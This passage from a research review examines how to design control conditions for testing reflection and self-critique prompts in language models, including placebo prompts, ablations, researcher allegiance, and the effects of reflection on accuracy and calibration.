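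Fresh sampling solved 18 more units than a retry with the failed program in the prompt. It solved 25 that the retry missed and missed 7 that the retry solved (*p* = 0.002 after correction for several tests). The prompts with code also said that the solution had failed and asked for a different one, so İşcan ran a sixth condition with that instruction and no code. It solved 23 units, close to fresh sampling, so the code is more likely than the instruction to have caused the gap. The code may anchor the model to its old approach, but it also roughly triples the length of the prompt, and İşcan could not separate the two explanations.

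Like the results of Dhuliawala's team, this is awkward for self-critique in general, since every critique requires the model to see its draft.

But the contents of the feedback also mattered. When the model could see the failed program, it solved 15 more units with the test facts than with the placebo (22 solved only with the facts, 7 only with the placebo; *p* = 0.004). Both conditions had the same number of attempts and the same statement that the program had failed, so a bare error signal can't explain the difference, though a specific one can. No condition asked the model to write a critique, so the study is better evidence about what information helps than about whether reflection does.

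The result is not yet secure. İşcan had already seen both 18-unit differences in an earlier run, then confirmed them with new programs on the same 290 units. In a separate sample of 60 units, the differences were only one unit each, and the placebo did better than the test facts by two units. That sample was too small to refute the main result, but it doesn't independently support it.

### Why 26 against 26 doesn't prove equivalence

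Fresh sampling and code plus test facts solved the same number of units, but mostly different ones. Each solved 20 that the other missed, and only 6 were solved by both. The tie seems to favour the third view, since elaborate feedback did no better than trying again, but two methods can tie either because they do the same thing or because their different strengths happen to balance.

The total is also imprecise. İşcan estimated the difference as zero, with a 95 percent interval of about 4.4 percentage points in either direction. Each method solved only 9.0 percent of the units, so the data are compatible with either method being better by nearly half that rate. To show equivalence, İşcan would have needed to set an equivalence margin in advance, as the COBRA team did, and find that the whole interval fell inside it. For a margin of 2 points, that would take roughly 1,400 units even if the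 true difference were zero.

The timing of the successes is another reason for caution. After two of the four rounds, code plus test facts had solved 17 units and fresh sampling only 8. Fresh sampling then caught up, with 7 new successes in the third round and 11 in the fourth. Its rounds were independent draws from the same prompt, so new successes should become rarer as the easier units drop out. The late surge was therefore luck, and another run might not end in a tie.

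### Reflection that includes a judge's reasons

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for reflection. It tests 12 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on writing programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting ordered lengths from as few pieces of stock as possible. Each program had to finish within the time limit, return a valid solution within 1 percent of the best possible, and use a prescribed method. A language model read the code to check the method.

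Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. The researchers continued from each failure in two ways. Under regeneration, the model started again from the original task. Under reflection, a separate call to the same model diagnosed the failure and wrote advice. The model then tried again with that advice and the failed program.

One reflective retry solved 94 of the 119 failures, while one regeneration solved 67, so more than half the failures needed only another attempt. After up to ten attempts in total, the counts were 117 and 110, and reflection's lead had shrunk from 27 to 7.

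The remaining lead doesn't measure the effect of reflection alone. Reflection also had an extra call and the earlier program, and its diagnosis drew on the program's output and the judge's written reasons for any rejection, neither of which regeneration received. One case shows how much those reasons could matter. On a stock-cutting problem, Claude Sonnet 5 found the best possible solution, 87 pieces, but labelled it optimal without proof, which the task forbids. It made the same mistake in all ten attempts under regeneration. Under reflection, the second attempt returned the same 87 pieces and added the missing check.

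This kind of mistake accounts for most of the difference. If the researchers had accepted unproven claims of optimality, the lead after one retry would have fallen from 27 to 8. Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 such claims, so the headline result depends heavily on one model.

How well reflection worked also depended on what the feedback contained. When the judge named a fault in the method, the next reflective attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the feedback was only that the solution wasn't good enough, it succeeded in 25 of 64. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures received this second kind of feedback, and after three attempts it had solved 75 problems with reflection and 76 without. After ten attempts, it had solved 80 with reflection and 77 without.

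Cheng and colleagues ran each combination of model, problem and method only once, so small differences may not recur. Still, their results and İşcan's both suggest that feedback that identifies a fault can beat another attempt or a bare error signal, as it did in Jiang's comparison of detailed feedback with a plain "wrong". In all three studies, however, the useful information came from outside the revising model, so they give little reason to expect the same benefit when a model has to find the fault unaided.

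### Easy, middling and hard questions

Question difficulty affects how much any of these methods can gain. If an attempt at a question succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the first attempt fails and an independent retry succeeds is

*p*(1 − *p*)

With an error signal, the retry therefore adds 25 percentage points on questions the model gets right half the time, but fewer than 5 on those it gets right 5 or 95 percent of the time. DeRubeis's group made a similar argument about patients.

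The effect of voting also depends on how difficult the question is. A majority vote over three attempts raises accuracy from 90 to 97 percent on easy questions. On questions that the model gets right only 30 percent of the time, it lowers accuracy to about 22 percent if the wrong attempts agree.

The claim that harder questions benefit more can mislead, because a harder exam leaves more mistakes to fix. Of the exams Renze and Guven used, GPT-4 did worst on analytical reasoning from the law-school exam, with 33 of 100 right, and the bare retry added 12, its largest gain on any exam. On SAT maths, it started with 90 right and gained 9. The retry therefore fixed only 18 percent of the mistakes on the law-school questions, against 90 percent on SAT maths.

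Later findings are mixed but fit the idea that gains are largest when a model is neither very strong nor very weak at the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found that strong models sometimes gained little and that weak ones sometimes could not revise effectively. In *Illusions of reflection*, the average pass rate rose by 31 points when models searched for existing trick questions, but by only 11 points on the harder task of inventing new ones.

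Difficulty could also determine which kind of retry is better. When İşcan sorted the failed units after the experiment, fresh sampling led code plus test facts by 8 units where the best earlier program had passed no public tests. Code plus test facts led by 10 where that program had passed at least a third of them. That makes sense, because repair is more likely to work on a program that is already nearly correct. But in a follow-up on 69 units from this second group, code plus test facts led fresh sampling by 6, which chance could explain (*p* = 0.07), and led the placebo by only 1.

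## Which comparison isolates the effect of one step

The three views conflict partly because their studies use different controls. Madaan's team compared specific feedback with generic feedback, Huang's team compared revised answers with first answers, and İşcan compared a full skill with its headings alone. These comparisons measure different things, so the results can all be right.

### Six controls for the four-step scaffold

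The scaffold in the Rome example has the model restate its claim, list reasons it may be wrong, check each reason and state its confidence. An experimenter can compare it with six simpler procedures. The table shows which explanations a win for the scaffold would rule out and which it would leave open.

| Control | Ruled out if the scaffold does better | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| No second pass | The first answers were already as good | Anything about the second pass |
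| Fresh attempt, without the draft | Having another attempt | Seeing the draft, a hint of error, extra text, the steps |
| Generic reflection prompt | A second look and a mild hint of error | A stronger hint, a longer prompt and reply, the steps |
| Length-matched placebo | The length and tone of the prompt | A longer reply, useful guidance of any kind, the steps |
| Labels-only control | The headings and layout | The instructions as a group, or their length |
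| Scaffold minus one step | Everything the other three steps supply | The step itself, or the text it adds |

In the condition with no second pass, the experimenter scores the saved first answers. This condition serves the same purpose as a waiting list in a therapy trial. Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018), in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, warn that waiting lists exaggerate a treatment's effect, partly because the wait can make patients worse. Prompt experiments avoid that problem because saved answers don't get worse.

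For a fresh attempt, the model answers the original question again without seeing its draft. Replacing one answer with another gains nothing on average, so a fair comparison takes a vote over as many answers as the model could write with the tokens the scaffold uses. If an answer takes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the scaffold adds 400, the scaffold should be compared with a vote over five answers. Unequal comparisons can produce false gains. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, withdrew an apparent gain of 6 percentage points for a method of allocating attempts because it vanished when the number of attempts was equal. Even then, the number of tokens may differ. In the study of failed programs, İşcan matched the number of new programs but not the length of the prompts.

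Comparison with a generic reflection prompt comes closest to answering the question developers ask, but the generic prompt's wording matters. "List reasons it may be wrong" suggests a mistake more strongly than "reconsider your answer" does, and this could raise the rates of both error correction and error introduction. "Your answer may be wrong. Reconsider it." would be a fairer control.

A length-matched placebo can show whether a prompt's content has an effect of its own. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there. The placebo, of roughly the same length, only asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice. Both reminders affected internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the specific one substantially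 increased features related to analysis and causal reasoning. This comparison covered the model's internal activity, so it doesn't show that the answers improved.

A placebo with no effect is hard to write, and İşcan's list of good programming practices probably had some effect. For the four-step scaffold, a placebo could keep the actions but direct them at wording instead of errors: restate the answer, list ways to word it better, apply each, and state how clear the result is. The model might still notice an error while rewording, so a tie between the scaffold and the placebo would be hard to interpret. *SRPO* (2026) describes a training method that uses a related control, which pairs a problem with a reflection written for a different one.

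A labels-only version of the scaffold might have the headings "Claim", "Possible errors", "Checks" and "Confidence" and nothing else. If it performs as well as the full scaffold, the steps may be useless, or the headings may be enough for a capable model to guess them. Neutral headings such as "Part 1" and "Part 2" would separate these two explanations. If the full scaffold does better, the reason is also unclear, because it differs from the labels-only version in procedure, length and number of instructions. İşcan makes this point about the coding skill and doesn't treat the comparison as a test of Popper's vocabulary alone.

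Removing one step tests that step most directly, but the shorter prompt will usually produce a shorter reply, so it helps to replace the step with filler of the same length. An experimenter could also reverse the step, changing "list reasons it may be wrong" to "list reasons it may be right". Locher and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Kim and colleagues (2012), in which some patients with panic disorder learned to breathe in a way that raised their carbon dioxide levels and others learned to lower them. Neither group did better than the other, and Kim's team credited the common factors. If the two prompts worked equally well, the direction of the search would seem not to matter, but weighing evidence in either direction might still help. İşcan wrote an "anti-skill" of this kind, which told the model to look for confirmation, but did not test it at scale on the programming problems.

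Some of these controls work best together. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan required a prompt to beat an untreated baseline and then a placebo of the same form. If the prompt passed only the first test, he attributed the gain to form. The order makes sense, but in a small study a prompt can fail the second test even when its content helps. On 40 hard programming units, the models solved 10 with information about past errors and 12 with the placebo. İşcan acknowledges that this doesn't show the two are equivalent.

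### Weak placebos in therapy trials

Therapy researchers have long disagreed about how to design a placebo. Many trials compare a therapy with supportive sessions, in which someone listens sympathetically but uses no particular technique. If the therapy does better, its supporters credit the technique, even though the supportive sessions were often fewer or shorter, the people who ran them had less training, and patients got no convincing account of why the sessions should help. Some placebos even kept patients from discussing the problem that had brought them there.

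Baskin, Tierney and colleagues (2003), in *Establishing Specificity in Psychotherapy*, tested whether such differences inflated the apparent effect of specific ingredients. They called a placebo structurally equivalent if it matched the therapy on features such as the number and length of sessions, format, therapist training and the topics patients could discuss. Therapies beat poorly matched placebos by about 0.47 standard deviations, but structurally equivalent ones by only about 0.15. About two-thirds of the apparent specific effect was therefore associated with poor matching. By the formula given earlier, a trial needs about 70 patients per group to detect an effect of 0.47 and about 700 for one of 0.15.

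No one randomly assigned the trials to have good or bad placebos, so the trials may have differed in other ways. A placebo can also match the treatment too closely. A fully trained therapist who offers a credible rationale and can discuss anything may start using real techniques, and then 0.15 would understate the specific effect. Locher and colleagues argue that a placebo has to be tailored to the treatment and include everything in it except the ingredient being tested. They also note that patients and therapists can't be blind to a conversation they are having.

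### Equal replies and equal effort

A prompt placebo can be weak in similar ways. Two 60-word prompts may produce replies of very different lengths, perhaps 400 words for a scaffold and 40 for a paragraph of general encouragement. The model does more computation when it writes more tokens, so the scaffold would have an advantage much like that of extra therapy sessions. Asking for the same number of sections under both prompts would reduce the difference in length. Setting a minimum length is riskier, because padding might distract the model.

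Long prompts can also fail for technical reasons. İşcan's full coding skill was nearly 4,900 tokens long, and one way of running the small model cut prompts off at 2,048 tokens without warning. Running the full skill that way would have been close to using no skill at all. Long replies can distort the scoring too. Wu and Aji (2025), whom İşcan cites, found that language-model judges rated longer answers with minor factual errors above shorter correct ones. Scoring with an answer key or program tests avoids that bias.

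Tuning effort is harder to equalise than length. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that improved accuracy but had nothing to do with the task. The prompts could describe a persona or a ritual, but could not mention mathematics when the questions were mathematical. The search generated 24 candidates, kept the best five and produced 24 variations in each of three further rounds. For Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2 percent accuracy over seven sets of questions. The best of seven standard strategies, which nobody had tuned to the questions, averaged 60.1 percent.

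The irrelevant prompts had no such advantage on two of the other three models, so irrelevance doesn't help in general. But the result shows that a placebo can have a strong effect, and that tuning a prompt can matter more than whether it makes sense. If an author writes twenty drafts of a scaffold but only one of the control, the comparison partly measures the effect of the extra drafts.

Luck adds to the problem when an author picks the best of many drafts. Suppose an author tests twenty versions of a scaffold, each on a different set of 200 questions, and all twenty have a true accuracy of 80 percent. The best version will score about 85 percent by chance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results on another, which removes this kind of luck. The control still needs as many drafts as the scaffold, because tuning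 also has a real benefit that carries over to new questions. Batorski and colleagues measured their results on questions they had kept out of the search.

### The PROMPT protocol

In *PROMPT*, Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026) apply dismantling to prompts and use that term for it. Each of their trials is a single model call with one prompt, one image and no memory of earlier calls. Before the confirmatory tests, they fixed the prompts, images, correct answers, hypotheses and decision rules. They randomised the trials and scored the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them.

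In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked at eye-test charts with 61 rotated letter Es and had to say which way each one pointed. The full prompt included a decoding rule for working out the direction from the shape, and a block that restricted free-form reasoning before the answer.

| Prompt | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 98.6% |
| Full prompt without the decoding rule | 50.1% |
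| Minimal prompt | 74.8% |
| Decoding rule without the reasoning block | within 2.3 points of the full prompt on every type of chart |

Removing the rule from the full prompt lowered performance by 48.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 43.2 to 53.7), but a developer who switched from the minimal prompt to the full one would gain only 23.8 points. The other 24.7 points are the gap between the minimal prompt and the scaffold without its rule, which did worse. Without the minimal prompt as a control, Hu's team could not have known that half of the rule's apparent benefit came from comparing the full prompt with a damaged scaffold.

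In 63 percent of the errors under the damaged scaffold, the model answered "right", the way an E normally points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the scaffold kept the model from using the method it would otherwise have used. This is plausible but untested.

The reasoning block made little difference when the rule was present. The largest difference between prompts with and without it was 2.3 points, well inside the 10-point margin set in advance for treating them as equivalent. Without the rule, removing the block lowered accuracy on one type of chart and raised it on another. The block's effect therefore depended on the rest of the prompt and on the type of chart.

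The result was weaker on real medical images. The team cropped 16 mammograms, rotated each to four positions, and asked the model for the direction from the chest wall to the nipple. The model was right 73.4 percent of the time with the full prompt and 59.4 percent without the rule. The difference of 14.1 points fell just short of the team's threshold of 15, and its confidence interval ran from −3.1 to 29.7. A later analysis that accounted for the repeated use of each image gave an interval of 3.5 to 24.6, so the rule probably helped. But one investigator supplied all the correct answers, and four rotations of 16 images are much weaker evidence than 64 separate images.

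The study used vision tasks, and none of its prompts had the model review an earlier answer. It is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't support any conclusion about reflection. The rule also gave the model information that any developer would put in the first prompt.

### Removing a step and adding it

Removing a step measures what it contributes alongside the other steps, while adding it to a generic prompt measures what it can do alone. The results differ if two steps catch the same mistakes, or if one step needs another to work.

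In an invented example, a model has given 100 wrong answers. The table shows how many more of them it corrects with one or both of two steps than with a generic reflection prompt.

| | Only step A | Only step B | Both steps | Gain from adding A to the generic prompt | Loss from removing A from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steps overlap | 20 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Step B depends on A | 2 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

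When the steps overlap, B also repairs 16 of the mistakes that A repairs. Removing A then makes little difference, and a developer might drop it as useless. Dropping B as well for the same reason would lose nearly all the benefit. RESiLIENT found this pattern with problem solving and behavioural activation.

The dependent steps could be "list reasons it may be wrong" (A) and "check each" (B). Adding only A or only B would have almost no effect, but removing either one from a prompt that has both would make that step seem responsible for nearly the whole effect.

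A factorial experiment tests every combination of steps, but averaging the results can hide how the steps interact. The average effect of A is nearly the same in the overlapping case (12 repairs) as in the dependent case (11). Researchers therefore need to report the result for each combination, and a four-step scaffold has 16. Another common design adds the steps one after another, but its results depend on the order. When the steps overlap, the first one added is credited with 20 repairs and the second with 4.

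LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, tested both removal and isolation on the same six components. They took 61 theorems from 12 mathematics papers, hid each theorem, and sorted the surrounding material into six kinds, such as definitions, mathematical objects and constraints. A model then tried to reconstruct the theorem from all six kinds, from five (removal), or from one (isolation). A language-model judge scored how closely each attempt matched the hidden theorem, from 0 to 1.

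With all components included, the average score was 0.607. Removing the constraints lowered the score the most, but only by 0.087, and the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When each component was tested alone, the objects scored highest, at 0.457, and the constraints scored only 0.348. The ranking therefore depends on whether components are removed or tested alone, as it does in the invented example. LaHue's team notes that prompts with one component were shorter and less natural, which could explain some of their low scores. The team didn't test a prompt with no components, so we can't tell how much the objects added.

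*NoeVera* (2026), which describes a system that combines document search with simulated experiments, reports a similar pattern. Removing any single component lowered the overall score of 0.80 by at most 0.03, while replacing the system's entire method of coordinating its components lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. The losses from single removals are about the size of the measurement error, so we can't tell from them which components matter. One removal changed the score by only 0.01 but more than doubled the number of simulations per question, from 1.6 to 3.4, so a step that adds no accuracy may still save computation.

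*Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing several components together as a standard control, because removing one at a time can miss such interactions. For the four-step scaffold, the most useful steps to remove together would be listing and checking. If accuracy fell much further than it did after either single removal, the two steps probably overlap. If it fell by about the same amount in all three cases, they probably depend on each other.

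### Researcher allegiance

Treatments tend to do better in trials run by people who favour them, a pattern called researcher allegiance. In a review of 146 meta-analyses, summarised in National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance*, the reviewers looked for investigators who had developed the therapy, trained or supervised its therapists, or advocated it. If a paper didn't contain enough information, they checked whether the investigator had already published results favouring the therapy.

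Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and its outcome, which corresponds to about 7 percent of the variation in results. But the causation could be reversed, since investigators may favour a therapy because it is better.

In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested this objection on trauma-focused therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder, which differ little in their results. If allegiance only reflected real superiority, it should not have predicted the results of these comparisons. Instead, it explained 12 percent of the variation across 29 comparisons. This is fair evidence of bias, although 29 comparisons are few and the therapies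 may not have been exactly equal.

Allegiance may also bias the research on allegiance itself. *allegiance effects* (2016), a blog post, highlights a finding from Munder's 2013 overview that meta-analysts who believed in the effect were more likely to find it. Wampold, the leading defender of common factors, co-wrote the paper on trauma therapies and Baskin's study of placebos. His involvement is a reason to want replications by people who expect the opposite, though it doesn't make either paper wrong.

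Allegiance can affect results without any dishonesty. Locher and colleagues note that investigators may train therapists better in the treatment the investigators prefer. Having the same therapists deliver both treatments doesn't solve the problem, because the therapists may prefer one of them. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013) raise this concern in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*

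In prompt studies, the person who invented the scaffold usually writes the control too, and has little reason to keep improving the control once the scaffold is ahead. For example, when Huang reran the constrained-writing task from *Self-Refine*, a clearer first prompt raised the score by more than self-correction did. Authors can also favour a method by choosing questions that suit it, as Wu's team did when it tested *CyberCorrect* on the three types of error the system was built to diagnose.

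The size of this bias across prompt studies is unknown. The simplest protection is to have the generic prompt written by someone who expects it to perform better, and to give that person the same practice questions and number of drafts as the scaffold's author.

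## Whether named steps improve calibration

The last step of the four-step scaffold, "state confidence", adds a number without changing the answer. Judging that number requires measures other than accuracy, and the usual ones can improve even when a prompt hasn't helped the model notice any mistakes.

### Two scores and what they can hide

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with results. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

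ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. The Brier score works answer by answer:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *f*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

Neither score isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

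Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with a stated confidence of 90 percent and 50 with 80 percent. It gets 35 of the 90 percent answers right and 25 of the 80 percent answers. A reflection prompt then makes it lower every stated confidence by 20 percentage points.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 80 percent, before reflection | 0.25 | 0.295 | 0.60 |
| 70 or 60 percent, after reflection | 0.05 | 0.235 | 0.60 |
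| 60 percent on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The prompt removes four-fifths of the calibration error but doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. A user with time to check only the least confident half would check the same 50 answers as before. The developer could have got the same result without the prompt by subtracting 20 from each figure. In the last row, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence figures don't help the user decide what to check.

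### How a review can lower confidence or raise it

Listing reasons against an answer, which psychologists call "considering the opposite", may bring up evidence that the draft ignored. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that this specific step reduced people's bias more than a general instruction to be fair and unbiased did. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), which has a model spread its probability over the possible answers, cites their paper. Rating every alternative can help because the ratings have to fit together. If they must add up to 100 percent, a model that gives one answer 40 percent can't give another 95. Checking facts before stating a confidence level could help too, provided that a check can show a fact is wrong.

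A critique that finds nothing wrong can do harm, because the model may treat it as fresh evidence for the answer. A clean review should count for more when the review catches mistakes more often. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, and its review flags 30 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. A clean review should then raise its confidence only from 60 to 66 percent.

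Models can raise their stated confidence much more than their results justify. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turbo answer multiple-choice questions and state its confidence, then told it to "continue to think, reflect on the answer of step 1" and answer again. The second instruction is a generic reflection prompt.

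| Questions | Accuracy, first then second answer (%) | Average confidence, first then second answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English grammar | 91.1, 91.6 | 88.9, 96.8 |
| Chinese legal examination | 33.4, 33.6 | 84.9, 92.0 |

Reflection barely changed accuracy but raised average confidence by 7 or 8 points. On grammar, it turned slight underconfidence into overconfidence. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so on the legal questions it was at least 0.51 before reflection and at least 0.58 after.

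The team also added a third step with a hint about the answer. When the hint was a random option introduced only by "the answer is", accuracy on the legal questions fell from 38.5 to 37.1 to 34.7 percent over the three steps, while confidence rose from 80 to 88 to 94 percent. The hint had less effect when the prompt attributed it to a judge. Third-step accuracy was then 28 points higher with a true hint than with a random one, compared with 42 points when the prompt named no source.

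The model wrote all its steps in one reply, so some of the rise in its confidence may come from a habit of giving higher numbers further down a list. In one example, it gave the same wrong answer three times with 90, 95 and 99 percent confidence. The study shows that generic reflection can harm calibration, but it doesn't show that named steps would do better, because Zhao's team didn't test a prompt with named steps.

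Confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how the researchers asked for it. The pattern resembles Tsui's blind spot. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. But the models rated all four options of each question, three-quarters of which were wrong, so any general fall in confidence would have lowered the error.

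### A neutral review against a search for flaws

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They used five public question sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with hidden steps) and SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong). The models often stated more than 85 percent confidence in wrong answers. This had little effect on their calibration on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where they were right more than 90 percent of the time, but they were poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, where they were right less than 40 percent of the time.

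The team compared four prompts. The basic one asked only for an answer and a confidence, the second added "step by step", the third had the model justify and rate each step, and the fourth asked for five guesses with a probability for each. The two step-by-step prompts did no better than the basic one on average, probably because these models reason in steps anyway. Asking for five guesses reduced the calibration error of every model except Claude, which became less accurate and worse calibrated.

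Other recent work also finds that prompts have weak effects. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images. The only prompting strategies that consistently improved calibration were variants that asked for several candidate answers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looked at whether the certainty of a model's wording matches its internal confidence. Prompts that had improved this match in older models made reasoning models more accurate but barely changed the match.

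Mei's team also varied how long Claude and o3-mini reasoned. The paper's summary says that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but the results are more mixed. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose much more. The clearest harm was on questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, where more reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. o3-mini was affected more than Claude.

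For the review, a model in a new session read the reasoning behind an earlier answer and stated its confidence in that answer, but could not change the answer. The neutral instruction was to "think about the reasoning trace", and the critical one was to "identify the flaws in the reasoning trace". A third version kept the critical wording but hid the confidence stated earlier. The team left out Gemini and used the three harder question sets.

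Averaged over the three models, the neutral review raised the ECE slightly and both critical reviews lowered it. This is evidence that a named step improves calibration, since the neutral and critical prompts differ by only a few words and use the same number of passes. But only DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved, mostly on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident and nearly doubled the share of answers to which it gave 90 to 95 percent confidence.

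One chemistry question shows both patterns. Claude picked a wrong option with 90 percent confidence, and all three reviews raised that to 95. In the critical review it wrote, "I don't detect any significant flaws in the analysis". o3-mini picked a different wrong option with 95 percent confidence, stayed at 95 after the neutral review, and dropped to 75 when asked to find flaws. But it didn't find the mistake and still called the wrong option plausible. It criticized the reasoning for lacking detail, a criticism that could also apply to a correct solution.

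The critical prompts may have lowered confidence uniformly. They helped most on SimpleQA, where most answers were wrong and almost any drop in confidence would have improved calibration. On StrategyQA, where the models were usually right, the version that hid the earlier confidence made calibration slightly worse. Mei's team measured average and worst-case calibration error but not discrimination, so we can't tell from its results whether the models got better at judging which answers were right or just became more doubtful.

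### Looking for bugs in a finished program

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured discrimination in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Three models attempted 100 real software repairs, then a second copy of each model reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it worked. One prompt asked only for that estimate. The other told the reviewer to explore the context, actively look for flaws and report them before estimating.

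| Model and share of repairs that worked | ECE, plain then bug search | Brier score, plain then bug search | AUROC, plain then bug search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 0.42, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.31 | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.65, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 0.37, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.26 | 0.55, 0.64 |

Calibration improved in all three models but remained poor. In GPT-5.2-Codex, the improvement was almost exactly the uniform shift of the worked example, with confidence falling by 11 points on repairs that worked and 12 on repairs that failed. When the researchers rescaled the plain review's estimates with a standard statistical correction, the ECE fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Unlike a prompt, the correction needs some repairs with known results, but after that it takes almost no further effort.

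In the other two models, the named steps may have added information. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. In one case, a plain reviewer gave 85 percent to a one-line fix for a library catalogue. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later part of the program would still drop the new field and gave the fix 25 percent, and the fix did fail. But with only 22 successful repairs for Gemini and 27 for Claude, neither difference between failed and successful repairs was statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09).

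The bug search also took an average of 23.4 actions, such as opening a file, against 12.7 for the plain review, and cost more than twice as much. Some of the gain could come from looking longer. Claude's AUROC of 0.64 was also no better than when it estimated the chance of success before any repair was written. Kaddour's team suggests that a plausible-looking repair anchors the reviewer, and that looking for bugs partly reverses this effect. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that agents are overconfident because they tend to justify actions they have already chosen. It also found that their confidence was useful for ranking but too high to use as a probability.

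### Better discrimination with worse calibration

A scaffold can also do the opposite of the worked example. In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs*, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025) had models grade conversations on rating scales. The base method asks the model for the probability that each possible rating is correct, then takes the most probable rating. The scaffold adds named steps for each rating, in which the model gives initial feedback, looks for errors or oversights in it, and gives final feedback before stating the probability. A debate version has the model argue for and against a rating instead.

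The last part of the method calculates confidence outside the model. The chosen rating gets a weight of 1, a rating one step away gets 1/2, and a rating two steps away gets 1/3. Confidence is the average of these weights over all the ratings, in proportion to the probability the model gave each one. Doubt between 4 and 5 therefore lowers confidence less than doubt between 1 and 5. The ablation used 314 private conversations, which gave about 15,000 ratings.

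| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate every option | 0.169 | 0.138 | 0.591 |
| With reflection steps | 0.301 | 0.256 | 0.697 |
| With debate | 0.322 | 0.256 | 0.700 |
| With reflection steps and distance weights | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.740 |

The reflection steps made the model better at telling right ratings from wrong ones, but nearly doubled both error scores. The distance weights then restored most of the calibration. The paper describes the complete method as best on every measure, but the method's ECE is slightly higher than that of the base method without reflection.

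When the probabilities add up to 1, the distance weights can only raise confidence in the chosen rating. The reflection steps may therefore have made the model underconfident, and the weights may have partly corrected this. A developer who looked only at the ECE would have dropped the steps that improved discrimination.

Reflection and debate had nearly the same results, as one would expect if any structured prompt works about as well as another. The gain over the base method doesn't show whether the structure matters, because the study didn't test a generic reflection prompt and the scaffolds also made the model write more.

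### Considering the opposite in forecasts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events after their training data ended. They compared 37 prompts with a control that only asked for a probability, and preregistered the analysis. Several prompts resemble considering the opposite. One asks for pros and cons, and another is a premortem, in which the forecaster imagines how a prediction could turn out wrong. The average Brier score was between 0.21 and 0.23, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

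| Prompt | Change in Brier score against the control |
|---|---|
| Pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Premortem | −0.008 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 |
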